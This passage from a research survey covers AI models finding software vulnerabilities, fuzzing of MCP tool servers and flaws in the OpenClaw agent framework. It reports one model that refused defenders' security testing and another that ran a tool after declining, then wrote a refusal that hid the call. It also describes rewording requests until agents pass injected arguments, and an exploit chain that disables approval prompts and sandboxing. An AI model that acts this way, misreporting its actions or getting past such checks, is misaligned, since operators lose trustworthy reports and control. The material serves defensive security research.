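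Forescout then set a more realistic task. It removed some of the easier flaws from an old version of OpenNDS, software that shows the login page on public Wi-Fi networks, and gave each model five runs to find a flaw that would let an attacker run code remotely. Three of the eight models succeeded at least once. Of the 40 runs, five found a real flaw of this kind, 28 reported something false and seven found nothing that qualified.

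In four of those five successes, the models found the same flaw, which already had a CVE record. They called it a heap overflow, which matches the public record, but Forescout's analysis had found a stack overflow. The models may therefore have been recalling the record rather than working from the code. In the fifth, Opus 4.6 found a command injection flaw that nobody had reported and that Forescout's researchers had missed when they examined the code by hand. This run is the best evidence in the test that a model can find an unrecorded flaw.

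*SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026), a much broader review by three NIST researchers and academic colleagues, rated published results by how much work was left to a human and how many of the findings proved correct. It concludes that language models in early 2024 mostly carried out steps that people had specified. By mid-2025 agents could search a given target without help, and by August 2025 their reports could be as accurate as an expert's. Open-weight models reached the same level in October 2026. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and AI agents did much of the reading and scoring. Two of the researchers then checked every step in the resulting timeline and agreed with the agents on the level of autonomy in 90% of the steps they kept.

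The review measures accuracy only on what a system reports, because nobody knows how many flaws it missed. *SWE-Test* (2026) points out that scoring models against a fixed list of known flaws is biased for the same reason. A model can do well on the list and miss everything outside it, or find a new flaw and get no credit.

People can now find some flaws with very little expertise. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes finding a flaw in a WordPress plugin with more than 40,000 active installations. The flaw could let an attacker make unwanted changes through a logged-in administrator's browser. Otto used two free models and took six hours to discover, test and report it. A third party confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and it has a CVE number.

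### How much depends on the model, and how much on the workflow?

Provos argues that finding vulnerabilities is "an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem". Testing this claim requires changing either the orchestration or the model while holding the other fixed.

Changing the workflow can greatly reduce false findings. In a test described on the blog clearbluejar, open-weight models running on a local computer looked for a known FreeBSD flaw. They found it but also reported 30 false findings. Adding a stage that checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw cut the false findings to five and kept the real one.

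PentesterLab summarises a test by Eddie Zhang of whether AI models and other tools could find a flaw in phpIPAM, a web application for managing network addresses. At the time, the flaw had no CVE record, advisory or public fix that a model could have memorised. The rule-based scanner Semgrep missed it. So did Strix, an autonomous AI tool, after nearly 12 hours and 60 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process). Large commercial models found it only some of the time. A model running on Zhang's own hardware found it every time, using a simple program that made it read the code file by file. Almost every model identified the flaw once it reached the right file, so most failures happened because the model never looked there.

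Results also depend on the model. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports two attempts to reproduce Anthropic's publicised finds with other models. The security company AISLE gave eight models the function containing a FreeBSD memory flaw, and all eight identified it, including one with 3.6 billion active parameters. But AISLE had already done the searching by choosing what to show them. The OpenBSD flaw was harder to identify, and one model that had caught the FreeBSD flaw classified the OpenBSD code as robust. In a separate test, Vidoc Security used the same coding agent with two models. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

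A newer comparison suggests that different models find different potential flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* covers a test published in November 2026 by the software security company Echo, which ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 on three packages with the same workflow. Only one of the 121 potential flaws appeared in all three models' results, and 100 came from a single model. Some of the disagreement may be chance, because each model ran only once on each package and Forescout's results varied considerably between runs of the same model. Cloudflare recommends using one model to find flaws and another to check them.

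The choice of model seems to matter most when turning a flaw into a working attack. Cloudflare found that other leading models caught a fair number of the same bugs as Mythos Preview, but often stopped before proving that an attacker could exploit them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) reports results for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. With occasional hints from people, Mythos gained full control over what code ran in 21 of 41 cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in two.

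Provos is right that discovery does not require a restricted model, but a good workflow does not make every weak model capable of it. He tried a smaller model, a cut-down version of Qwen 3.5, and it could not run the workflow. Many of these comparisons also come from companies that sell security workflows and benefit if readers believe the workflow matters most.

### How many reports are false?

Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find an unrecorded flaw in the Linux kernel, with about 50 false reports for every true one. Later figures for the share of reports that are correct range from 3% to over 90%, largely because some people count everything the model suggests and others count only what is left after several rounds of checking.

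Checking eliminated most of the alerts when Forescout examined the then-current version of OpenNDS. RAPTOR, an open-source workflow that has AI agents review the output of code scanners, produced 72 alerts and rejected 66. Another agent tested the remaining six on a running copy and rejected four. The last two were real, previously unknown flaws. RAPTOR did not find the command injection flaw that Opus 4.6 had found by reading the code. RAPTOR started from the alerts of two rule-based scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, which cannot follow data from a C program into a shell script.

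PentesterLab describes a similar problem with false findings. Joseph Thacker and a partner, JD, spent five months building a bot to find flaws in websites. About 80% of its raw findings were false, and an agent whose only job was to disprove them reduced this to around 60%. The pair still reported 126 vulnerabilities. Companies accepted or were still considering 77, had already received 35 from someone else, and closed 14 as informative or not applicable.

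| System | What the figure counts | Share that held up | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on the Linux kernel, 2025 | Raw reports | About 1 true to 50 false | Irregular |
| RAPTOR on OpenNDS | Raw alerts | 2 of 72 | Forescout |
| RAPTOR on OpenNDS | Alerts left after its own filtering | 2 of 6 | Forescout |
| Thacker and JD's bot | Raw findings | About 20% | PentesterLab |
| Thacker and JD's bot | Findings left after the disproving agent | About 40% | PentesterLab |
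| Echo's three models | Serious findings put through an automated test | 42 of 55 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| XBOW's agent, 2025 | Closed bug-bounty reports, checked by staff before submission | 72% of 886 | Lbath and colleagues |
| Mythos Preview | Findings assessed by independent firms | 90.6% of 1,752 | Lbath and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with a published workflow | Reports on one production codebase | 94.5% | Lbath and colleagues |

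The high figures at the bottom show what a careful operator can achieve, but they don't predict what a maintainer will receive from strangers, who may send raw output. Lbath and colleagues put the share of valid reports at about 5% for the data-transfer tool curl in 2025 and 97% for the encryption library wolfSSL. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said in KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026) that the models became noticeably better in early 2026. By October he was describing a large volume of good reports.

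Cloudflare blames part of the noise on models' bias towards reporting bugs when asked to find them, whether or not the code has any, usually with words such as "potentially". AISLE tested this with harmless code in which user input seemed to flow into a database query, but the program discarded the input a few lines later. Of the 13 Anthropic models it tried, only Opus 4.6 clearly got the answer right.

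Running the code settles many such cases. But a function that crashes when run in isolation may never crash in the full program, and Echo warned that passing its automated test did not mean a maintainer had confirmed the flaw.

### What does a find cost?

Provos paid about $30 to investigate a moderately sized codebase with Sonnet 4.6 and about $150 with Opus 4.6. Investigations with either model used around 10 million tokens. GLM 5.1 averaged 27 million but has a lower price per token, so it cost about as much as Sonnet. An investigation may find nothing, so finding a flaw costs more on average than these figures unless every investigation succeeds.

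In Echo's test, three searches with Claude Mythos cost $303 in total, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3. That works out to about $12, $4 and $2.50 for each finding that passed the automated test. Echo said the prices reflected its own terms of access.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports an even lower figure from the security company A Security, $0.81 per validated finding with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compared with $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had planted the flaws in web applications built for the test, and gave each model the same 100 leads to investigate. These figures cover only the cost of confirming leads and exclude discovery.

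These sums leave out the time people spend checking, reporting and fixing the flaws. A cheap model can add to that work if it produces more false findings, but a defender can afford to have it read everything. Zhang's file-by-file search used 120 million tokens, twice as many as Strix, but he ran the model on his own machine, so the extra tokens cost little more than electricity. He later ran the same program on myVesta, a server control panel, and within eight hours it found a command injection flaw that nobody had reported.

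### Where models still fail

The missing check on the invented delete tool is easy to spot because a similar tool a few lines away has one. Real authorisation rules can be much harder to read. They may depend on a person's role, which customer's data that person is handling, or an earlier approval, and the checks may be in several programs. If the code has no correct example and the documentation doesn't explain the rule, the model has little evidence of what the owner intended.

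Testing such a rule is also harder than triggering a crash, because the agent needs at least two accounts with different rights and has to stay logged in to both. Thacker and JD's bot at one point used 80% of its tokens trying to log in, so they eventually set aside a physical computer with an ordinary browser to keep the sessions open. The bot could reliably reach flaws that let one user access another's data only after that change. Those flaws accounted for much of the serious damage it found an attacker could do.

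Even a successful test may not settle whether a behaviour is a flaw. In Echo's comparison, GLM-5.3 rated one behaviour of an npm package, a JavaScript library with more than 350 million downloads a month, as a critical flaw. Claude Mythos rated it high, the automated check rated it low, and GPT-5.6 Sol classed it as documented behaviour, not a bug. To resolve the disagreement, somebody has to ask the maintainers what the package is supposed to do, because running the code again would not show that.

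## How are unrecorded flaws in agents' tools found at scale?

Most of the searches in the previous section examined one program at a time. GitHub hosts tens of thousands of MCP servers, far too many to examine that way. MCP makes it easier to automate the search because every server lists its tools in the same format, so a program that can read one list can find the entry points of almost any server.

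Two research systems from 2026 search for unrecorded flaws in agents' tools. VIPER-MCP, published in May, looks for dangerous operations in a server's code, then tries to get an agent to trigger them. ToFu, published in October, uses a tool's description to work out which inputs the tool should reject, then tests whether it does.

### How VIPER-MCP confirms a flaw

VIPER-MCP starts with the taint queries described earlier, which produce alerts that name a file and some line numbers. One file can contain the handlers of several tools, so an alert doesn't show which tool an agent would have to call. Sun and colleagues therefore match each alert to a tool and then test it on a running server:

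1. **Trace the input.** The queries look for unprotected routes from a tool's arguments to dangerous functions. They cover 93 such functions in JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 in Python.
2. **Find the tool.** More queries record where every function begins and ends. The smallest function that encloses the start of the route is the handler, which identifies the tool. If there are several candidates, VIPER-MCP tests each one.
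3. **Write a request.** A language model receives the tool's argument types, the route and the relevant code. It writes four requests in everyday language, each in a different style, that might lead an agent to call the tool with a harmful value.
4. **Run the request.** A test agent connected to the server reads the request and makes its own choice of tool and arguments.
5. **Watch the sinks.** VIPER-MCP attaches a hook, a small piece of monitoring code, to each dangerous function from step 1. The hook records every call and its arguments, so the evidence doesn't depend on what the agent reports.
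6. **Score, rewrite and repeat.** A model scores the attempt, another model call rewrites the request, and the process returns to step 4.

An ordinary fuzzer favours inputs that reach new code. That wouldn't show whether an agent had chosen the right tool, so VIPER-MCP uses two scores from 0 to 10 instead. The structure score depends mainly on whether the agent called the intended tool. The parameter score measures how far the harmful value got: whether it arrived at the tool, whether it reached the sink, and whether the characters that make it harmful were still there. The system favours requests with high fitness when it chooses what to rewrite:

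fitness = structure score + parameter score − penalties

The penalties grow by half a point each time it picks the same request, and by another half point each time it picks any request aimed at the same target. This keeps it from devoting the whole search to one promising lead.

Two scores also help show what went wrong. If the agent picked another tool, the model changes the framing of the request but keeps its goal. If the agent picked the right tool but the value didn't get through, the model changes only the value. Changing both at once could undo the half that already worked.

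Sun and colleagues describe this process on context-sync, a server whose tool for the version-control program Git puts a file path into a shell command without checking it. In the first round, the agent called the right tool but supplied a normal path. By the third round, the request contained a value that would have injected a command, but the agent made the special characters harmless when it wrote the tool call. VIPER-MCP detected this by comparing the call with the value in its request. It then reworded the request until the agent passed the value unchanged, and the attack had a visible effect in the eighth round.

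Another server, lanhu-mcp, expects a project number inside a web address but never checks that the value is a number. The agent kept substituting an ordinary number, and a path traversal took five rounds to succeed. Both servers would have looked safe after a single attempt, although neither had blocked anything.

### The scan of 39,884 repositories

Sun and colleagues collected 47,647 public repositories from GitHub and removed those that were not MCP servers or used other programming languages, which left 39,884. VIPER-MCP found 106 zero-days in them. During a search, it counts an attempt as a hit once the attacker's value reaches the sink, even if something like a missing program prevents any damage. But for the scan, Sun and colleagues counted a flaw only if the attack had an observable effect.

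They reported the flaws to the developers, and 67 had CVE numbers by the time the paper appeared. The other 39 were confirmed but had no CVE number.

VIPER-MCP's scan found about one flaw for every 376 repositories, but it could have missed others. The tool looks only for command injection, SSRF and path traversal. It also has to start each server in an isolated environment, and some servers need outside services that are not available there.

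On a random sample of 500 servers, the full process took an average of 15 minutes per server. The taint analysis took less than 90 seconds of that, and model calls and running the test agent took most of the rest.

### How many flaws does VIPER-MCP miss?

Sun and colleagues compared VIPER-MCP with two existing scanners on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two security experts had examined and found clean. One scanner, MCPSafetyScanner, uses a group of agents to probe a running server without guidance from its code. The other, Cisco's MCP Scanner, relied in this test on descriptions of the tools and information about the server.

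| Scanner | Vulnerable servers missed | Clean servers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 10 of 130 (7.7%) | 0 of 130 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 83 of 130 (63.8%) | 56 of 130 (43.1%) |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 95 of 130 (73.1%) | 32 of 130 (24.6%) |

The test favours VIPER-MCP, since 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers were in the set only because VIPER-MCP had found their flaws. The other 63 had flaws that other people had already made public.

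Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to types of flaw that VIPER-MCP doesn't look for, such as SQL injection, where part of an input becomes a database command. The flaws it discovered itself all belong to the three types it does look for, so the ten misses must be among the 63 public cases. It therefore missed 16% of the public cases, about twice the headline miss rate.

The paper gives only totals for the other two scanners, but these are enough to calculate the fewest public cases each could have missed. MCPSafetyScanner detected 47 vulnerable servers, so it missed at least 16 of the 63 public cases, or 25%. Cisco's scanner detected 35, so it missed at least 28, or 44%. VIPER-MCP therefore does better on the public cases too, but its lead there could be much smaller than in the table.

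The 63 public cases are not a random sample of unrecorded flaws either, because somebody had already found each one, and Sun and colleagues kept only servers they could run that were written in languages VIPER-MCP supports.

The full VIPER-MCP system triggered a flaw on 120 of the 130 vulnerable servers, and removing any one of three parts lowered that number. It fell to 85 without the step that matches alerts to tools, to 77 when the system chose the next request at random instead of by score, and to 86 when it used one rewriting strategy for every kind of failure.

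The choice of model made an even bigger difference. In a separate test on the same 130 servers, Sun and colleagues tried 25 pairings of five models. In each pairing, one model acted as the test agent and one wrote and scored the requests. The best pairing succeeded on 88 servers. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the requests, no pairing succeeded on more than two, because it usually refused. A model's safety training can therefore stop defenders from testing their own software.

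### How ToFu turns a description into a test

VIPER-MCP needs a list of dangerous functions, but some flaws aren't tied to any particular function. Suppose the description of a tool's argument reads "a file within the workspace". Opening a file is normal for that tool, and is a flaw only when the file is outside the workspace. Even then, the tool doesn't crash and the call looks successful.

Ananto and colleagues use the tool's description as the test oracle. Developers write the description so that a model can use the tool, but it also indicates what the tool should not do. A file path and a web address may both have the type "string", and only the description shows that they need different checks.

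Each of ToFu's 74 checks specifies which arguments it applies to, which hostile inputs to try, what must not happen, and what evidence would show that it did. The path traversal check, for example, applies to arguments that name files. It tries names that lead outside the permitted folder and looks at which files the tool opened. It works out each file's real location, so a symbolic link can't disguise it.

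Before fuzzing starts, a language model, GPT-4.1, reads each tool's description and picks the relevant checks, about three per tool on average. For some checks, it also decides whether the tool should refuse a hostile input, return a harmless default such as an empty list, or accept it. It then suggests about eleven starting inputs. A conventional fuzzer varies these for 60 seconds and keeps the variations that reach new code. Ordinary code, rather than the model, judges the results by applying the checks. The verdict still depends partly on the model's decision about what the tool should refuse, so a misread description can produce a false alarm or hide a flaw.

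The evidence ToFu can collect depends on the server's programming language. In Python servers, it can record sensitive operations, such as which files the tool opens and which addresses it contacts. It can't do this in JavaScript servers, where it mostly tests whether the tool accepts an input that one of ToFu's checks classifies as hostile.

One JavaScript server, webpage-screenshot-mcp, has a tool that takes a web address and returns a picture of the page. The server checks that the address has a valid format but not that it leads to a web page. ToFu gave the tool an address pointing to a file on the server's disk, and the tool returned a picture of the file's contents.

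### What ToFu found

Ananto and colleagues started from a public collection of 13,875 MCP server records. They kept active Python or JavaScript projects with at least ten GitHub stars (user bookmarks). Many of these servers did not install or needed accounts, and only 273 completed at least one tool call successfully. Those 273 offer 3,405 tools, but ToFu could not run all of them.

ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs. Ananto and colleagues reviewed them by hand, rejected 103 as not vulnerable and removed 152 duplicates. The remaining 253 bugs affect 343 tools on 118 servers, since several tools can share the same faulty code.

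| Class of bug | Number | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | The tool returns an attacker's text with any code in it intact, which is dangerous if a browser displays it |
| Path traversal | 64 | The tool reaches files outside its folder |
| Log injection | 58 | An input containing line breaks adds false entries to the server's log |
| SSRF | 7 | The server sends requests to addresses the attacker chooses |
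| Data exfiltration | 5 | The tool reads a sensitive file and then sends data out |
| Command injection | 3 | Part of an input runs as a command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | The tool doesn't delete a file it created |

The number of bugs alone overstates how much an attacker could gain. Reflected output and log injection make up 68% of the total, and although both are real bugs, they do little harm in many settings. Only 74 of the bugs belong to the three classes that VIPER-MCP looks for, which can let an attacker access files, run commands or reach an internal network.

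Some servers caused damage during the tests. One deleted files outside its workspace, another closed terminal sessions that did not belong to it, and a third started new processes without limit. Ananto and colleagues recommend running such tests only in a sandbox.

Without the language model, ToFu still produced about two thirds as many candidates, but nearly all were reflected output or log injection, and it found no path traversal, SSRF or command injection. Running all 74 checks on every tool, instead of only those the model picked, more than doubled the number of reports. On tools that ToFu had not flagged before, more than 90% of the reports were false. That run also found 13 real bugs that ToFu had missed because the model had not picked the right check.

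Repeated scans find different bugs. Three runs with the same settings and the same model output produced 436, 428 and 427 candidate bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three. Running longer also helps. Of the 253 confirmed bugs, 22 appeared only in longer runs, after two to 70 minutes of fuzzing a tool.

### Why tools cannot trust arguments written by a model

ToFu sends hostile values to the tool without using an agent. If a well-trained model would never write such values, many of the bugs would be harmless in practice.

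The VIPER-MCP cases partly support this objection. Agents did correct suspicious arguments, sometimes several times in a row, but not consistently, and the attack eventually succeeded once the request was reworded. An attacker can automate that trial and error as Sun and colleagues did.

Ananto and colleagues found a more direct route in their experiments with repeated text. In the example they describe in full, the agent framework LangGraph ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with instructions to decline dangerous requests. The tools were harmless stand-ins with alarming names. The model at first declined to call one of them, but after the attacker reworded the request, it produced the call with exactly the arguments the attacker had written, and LangGraph ran it immediately. The model wrote a refusal only after the tool had returned its result, so someone who read only the model's last message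 would think the tool had not run.

A stronger model might resist more often than this small one, but the weakness in the framework is the same. LangGraph checked that the output was a properly formed tool call but not whether the call should run.

The handler is the last place to stop such a value, so it has to treat every argument as if an attacker had written it. A stranger can exploit a bug that ToFu found only if the server has access to something worth attacking and the stranger can get text to the agent.

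### Different methods on the same servers

Ananto and colleagues ran five other methods on their 273 servers. One was Claude Sonnet 5, which gave a verdict on each tool without running it. Another was ToolFuzz, which tests whether an agent can use a tool correctly and was not designed to find security flaws.

| Method | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 119 | 71 |
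| ToFu | 118 | |
| CodeQL | 95 | 56 |
| ToolFuzz | 92 | 56 |
| VIPER-MCP, taint queries only | 48 | 36 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 46 | 23 |
| VIPER-MCP, confirmed by its test agent | 11 | 7 |

These figures are not a ranking, because ToFu's total is what remained after manual review, while many of the other alerts concern unrelated problems. On one server, for example, CodeQL raised 59 alerts about matters such as the logging of sensitive values, not about inputs to the tools.

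VIPER-MCP did worse here than in its developers' own test. Its taint queries flagged 48 servers, but its agent confirmed a flaw on only 11. On directus-mcp, the queries found the SSRF flaw that ToFu also reported. The agent then called the tool with an ordinary public address, which did no harm, so VIPER-MCP did not confirm the flaw. Yet Sun and colleagues list directus-mcp among the servers where VIPER-MCP found an SSRF flaw that later got a CVE number. The agent's choices vary between runs, so a failed confirmation is weak evidence that a server is safe.

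Four of the 11 confirmations were on servers where ToFu reported nothing. In all four cases, the tool was meant to run code or commands that the caller supplies, and Sun and colleagues do not count that as a flaw. VIPER-MCP may therefore raise more false alarms in practice than its score of zero on the 130 clean servers suggests.

ToFu didn't flag some servers that other methods did. About 63% of these failed to start properly or rejected every input before their main code ran. One server for the content-management system Sitecore has 123 tools, and all but one failed because ToFu had no account to log in with. A method that only reads code doesn't need a running server or an account.

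### Testing whole agents and reading whole repositories

Before VIPER-MCP, *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented AgentFuzz, which also steers a fuzzer through an agent's model. AgentFuzz tests an agent application rather than a separate tool server. It writes prompts and looks for ones that lead the agent's model to a dangerous operation in the agent's own code. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* describes this as a form of directed greybox fuzzing, which aims at chosen places in the code and uses partial information about each run to get closer to them. The flaws AgentFuzz found had received 23 CVE numbers by the time of publication.

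Another system, AgentDoS, uses a similar approach to look for prompts that make an agent exhaust its computing resources. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* reports that AgentDoS found 36 zero-days in 16 of the 20 widely used open-source agents tested, and 15 of the flaws have CVE numbers. Such a flaw can stop an agent from working, but doesn't by itself let an attacker steal data or take control.

In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) used only static analysis, which reads code without running it. They examined 222 Python MCP servers, each with more than 100 stars, using the code-analysis tools CodeQL and Joern, and ran Cisco's scanner on some of them. They found at least one weakness in 191 servers (86%) and reported 15,962 findings in total.

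Missing permission checks account for 30% of those findings, exposure of sensitive information for 16%, and missing logins for 15%. VIPER-MCP looks for none of these. Of the three, ToFu looks only for some leaks of sensitive information. A missing login may not be a flaw if the server runs on its owner's computer and only the owner can start and reach it.

The nearly 16,000 flaws in the count are therefore only suspected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the 54 Joern queries, and Kumar and colleagues revised them until they ran without errors, which doesn't show that their matches are real flaws. The study also places 66% of the 191 servers in its High or Very High risk groups. It calculates these groups by comparing the servers with each other, so a "High" server is risky relative to the rest of the sample, not by an outside standard.

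### What each method can and cannot see

| Method | What it examines | What counts as a finding | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | Routes from a tool's arguments to listed sinks | A test agent causes a visible effect | Other types of flaw, and servers that won't start |
| ToFu | Arguments whose descriptions imply a limit | The tool breaks a rule, and a person confirms it | Flaws that need several calls, and tools that need an account |
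| AgentFuzz | Routes from a prompt to sinks in an agent's code | A prompt reaches the sink | Flaws that don't involve such a sink |
| AgentDoS | How an agent uses and releases resources | A prompt exhausts a resource | Flaws that expose or change data |
| Kumar and colleagues | The code of a whole repository | The code matches a query | Whether anybody could exploit the match |

Any of these methods would struggle to detect the missing ownership check in the invented document server. VIPER-MCP would miss it for the same reason a path traversal rule would, and ToFu's library has no check for ownership. A static query for missing permission checks might flag the delete tool, but the alert would be one of thousands, and many of the others might concern tools that anyone is supposed to use.

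Flaws that involve several tools are another gap. One tool may save a value safely, and a second may later read it back and use it dangerously. ToFu tests each tool separately, and Ananto and colleagues leave such sequences to future work. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) describes a fuzzer for these flaws in agents.

The differences in method also explain why the studies report such different flaw rates. Kumar and colleagues found weaknesses in 86% of the servers they studied, ToFu found bugs in 43% of those it tested, and VIPER-MCP found about one flaw for every 376 repositories. The 86% figure is based on matches in the code, while VIPER-MCP's rate is based on attacks that worked through an agent, in three classes of flaw. None of these figures can be used as the share of all MCP servers that an attacker could break into.

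### Do the results apply to widely used software?

Many of the affected servers have few users. Sun and colleagues list seven examples of what VIPER-MCP found. Three are fairly popular: bytebot (11,000 stars), PromptX (3,700) and lanhu-mcp (1,700). The other four have fewer than 300 stars each. Stars are only a rough guide to the number of users, because they count people who bookmarked a project, not people who run it.

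The available evidence doesn't suggest that popularity removes these flaws. Popular projects could be safer because more people read their code and report problems, but they could also be more exposed because they tend to have more features and attackers have more to gain from them. AgentDoS found flaws in 16 of 20 widely used agents, and 15 of those 16 had more than 10,000 stars. Kumar and colleagues' sample included servers with up to 38,167 stars, although their findings are unconfirmed. Google's database server and the Atlassian server with four million downloads, whose flaws were described earlier, are also widely used.

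VIPER-MCP confirmed a flaw on 11 of the 273 servers with at least ten stars, or on seven (2.6%) if tools meant to run code are excluded. That 2.6% is about ten times the rate in its scan of 39,884 repositories. But Ananto and colleagues had limited the smaller set to servers that ran successfully, while the large scan included servers that VIPER-MCP could not fully test. The gap may therefore reflect which servers worked more than how well their developers wrote them.

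The studies show that the same mistakes occur in popular and obscure projects, but they don't show how often popular projects have serious ones. To measure that, somebody would have to run the same method on servers grouped by number of users and count only confirmed flaws. Such a study would still leave out commercial agents whose code isn't public. VIPER-MCP can't analyse those, and ToFu could test them only from the outside.

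## What have AI systems found in agent frameworks?

The best-documented case is OpenClaw, an agent that often has access to its owner's email and messaging apps. Its maintainers had published 535 security advisories by the end of April 2026, according to a post on the OpenClaw blog by its creator, Peter Steinberger. Several security companies have described some of these flaws and say their AI systems found them.

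### Checks that let the wrong person in

In February 2026, AISLE said its AI analyser had found 15 of the 73 vulnerabilities OpenClaw had disclosed by then, more than any other reporter. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort, AISLE's co-founder and chief scientist, lists one critical, nine high-severity and five moderate-severity flaws.

The critical flaw was in an extension that lets people phone the agent. The owner gives the extension an allowlist of phone numbers it may answer, but the extension accepted any number that ended with the digits of an approved one. It also accepted calls with no number. An anonymous caller could therefore reach the agent and have it use its tools, which on many machines include running commands.

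This flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity, but according to GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-4rj2-gpmh-qq5x* (2026), it affected only OpenClaw installations that had the optional extension. In the CVE record published by GCVE (2026), CISA assessed that an attacker could automate the attack and gain total control, but listed no exploitation as of March.

Most of AISLE's other finds were also failures to check who was asking:

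- In the chat service Nextcloud Talk, OpenClaw recognised approved people by their display names, which a stranger could imitate.
- On the streaming site Twitch, the owner could list who was allowed to use the agent, but OpenClaw didn't enforce the list.
- OpenClaw's gateway, the central program that other parts connect to, skipped its check of a device's identity if the request included a login token. It did this before finding out whether the token was valid.

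Two of the high-severity flaws were in how OpenClaw checks commands. It compares each command with the owner's list of approved ones, but it did not parse commands exactly as the shell does, so an unapproved command could pass the check inside one that looked approved.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) classifies 470 OpenClaw advisories. It identifies both mistakes, identities that can change and command rules that parse a command's text incorrectly, as recurring design flaws.

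### Addresses and file paths that nobody checked

Endor Labs, which sells code-scanning software, found seven flaws in OpenClaw with an AI-driven scanner. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* lists the first six. Three were SSRF flaws, caused by poorly checked addresses in the gateway tool, the image tool and the sign-in for the Urbit network. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw vulnerabilities exposed by AI-powered code scanner* explains that, depending on the setup, an attacker could reach internal services or the cloud metadata service, which supplied the stolen credentials in the Zenity attack described earlier.

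Two more flaws involved webhooks, which are addresses where an outside service sends automatic notices. OpenClaw did not reliably verify notices that appeared to come from the telephone services Telnyx and Twilio, so an outsider could forge them. The sixth was a path traversal flaw in file uploads through the browser.

The seventh was also path traversal, in a tool that edits files. According to *AI SAST Finding* (Kennedy, 2026), if the owner had set up a sandbox, the tool refused any path that led outside it. Without a sandbox, the default for an installation outside a container, the tool wrote to or deleted whatever file the path named. An attacker with a valid access token could try to add their own login key, turn off OpenClaw's authentication or delete system files. As in the invented document server, the programmer had written the right check in one place but not in another.

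The security company Praetorian reported two flaws in the part of OpenClaw that controls a browser. One was a missing login check, which let an attacker already on the machine take over browser sessions and steal credentials. The other was a path traversal that let an attacker write files outside the intended folder.

### A safe program that could read secrets

OpenClaw has a list of programs it treats as safe to run, including jq, a small tool for extracting values from structured data. jq can also read environment variables, which are settings that an operating system passes to a program, so OpenClaw blocked the keyword for reading them. Researchers at Tencent's Zhuque Lab found a second way to read them, also built into jq, that OpenClaw had not blocked. Environment variables often hold secrets, so the flaw could expose the owner's cloud keys, passwords for code repositories and keys for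 paid AI models.

This was one of 33 flaws reported in Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities*, 17 of them critical or high-risk. Eighteen of the 33, including this one, were in OpenClaw, and ten of those were high-risk. The other 15 were in projects including Langflow, a framework for building agents, and the Linux kernel.

In the Langflow flaw (CVE-2026-33873), the framework ran Python code from its AI assistant on the server as part of checking it. A logged-in user without administrator rights could influence what the assistant's model wrote and so run their own code on the server. Tencent calls this a new risk common to agent frameworks. Running untrusted text as code is an old mistake, but here the text came from a model that the framework's developers had trusted.

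### One flaw that two AI systems found

In January 2026, two companies' AI systems found the same flaw in OpenClaw's web control page. The page accepted the gateway's address from a link, immediately connected to that address and sent it the owner's login token. An attacker could therefore collect the token by getting the owner to open a link.

*1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (depthfirst, 2026) describes how the company's scanner read the source code and traced the gateway's login token through three files. Each step looked harmless alone. A stolen token was useless against most installations because they accepted connections only from their owner's machine. A researcher then found that the gateway also failed to check which website had opened a connection. If the owner simply visited a malicious page, it could use their browser to reach the gateway, log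 in with the token, switch off the approval prompts and sandbox, and run commands.

The security company Ethiack gave its AI tester, Hackian, the address of a running copy of OpenClaw and no source code. Hackian recovered the web page's source from a debugging file that the server exposed. *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) reports that Hackian found the token leak in about an hour and 40 minutes and that a separate component confirmed it. The CVE record at GCVE cites both companies' accounts. OpenClaw fixed the flaw within days, but two independent discoveries in such a short time suggest that an attacker with similar tools could have found it too.

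### Copies and rewrites of OpenClaw

Many products include OpenClaw's code or imitate its design. In *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026), the Chinese 360 Vulnerability Research Institute describes searching OpenClaw and ten of these products with an AI agent built to find vulnerabilities. The institute confirmed 23 flaws, four of them in OpenClaw.

In one of the four, before running a script, OpenClaw checked that the owner had approved it but not whether anyone had changed it since. An attacker who replaced the script's contents after approval could run their own code as if the owner had approved it.

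Products that bundled OpenClaw inherited its flaws. One included a version with a known login flaw because its developers had not yet packaged the fixed release. Developers who rewrote the code from scratch avoided inherited flaws but often repeated OpenClaw's mistakes. One rewritten agent blocked requests to internal addresses but, like OpenClaw, missed an alternative way of writing them. Another took file names from chat attachments without checking them, so a sender could place files outside the agent's folder.

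Some developers created a flaw while trying to add protection. One product required a six-digit pairing code and blocked anyone who guessed too often. But it identified visitors by information they supplied, so an attacker could pose as a different visitor for every guess and eventually find the code.

### Flaws in the libraries beneath

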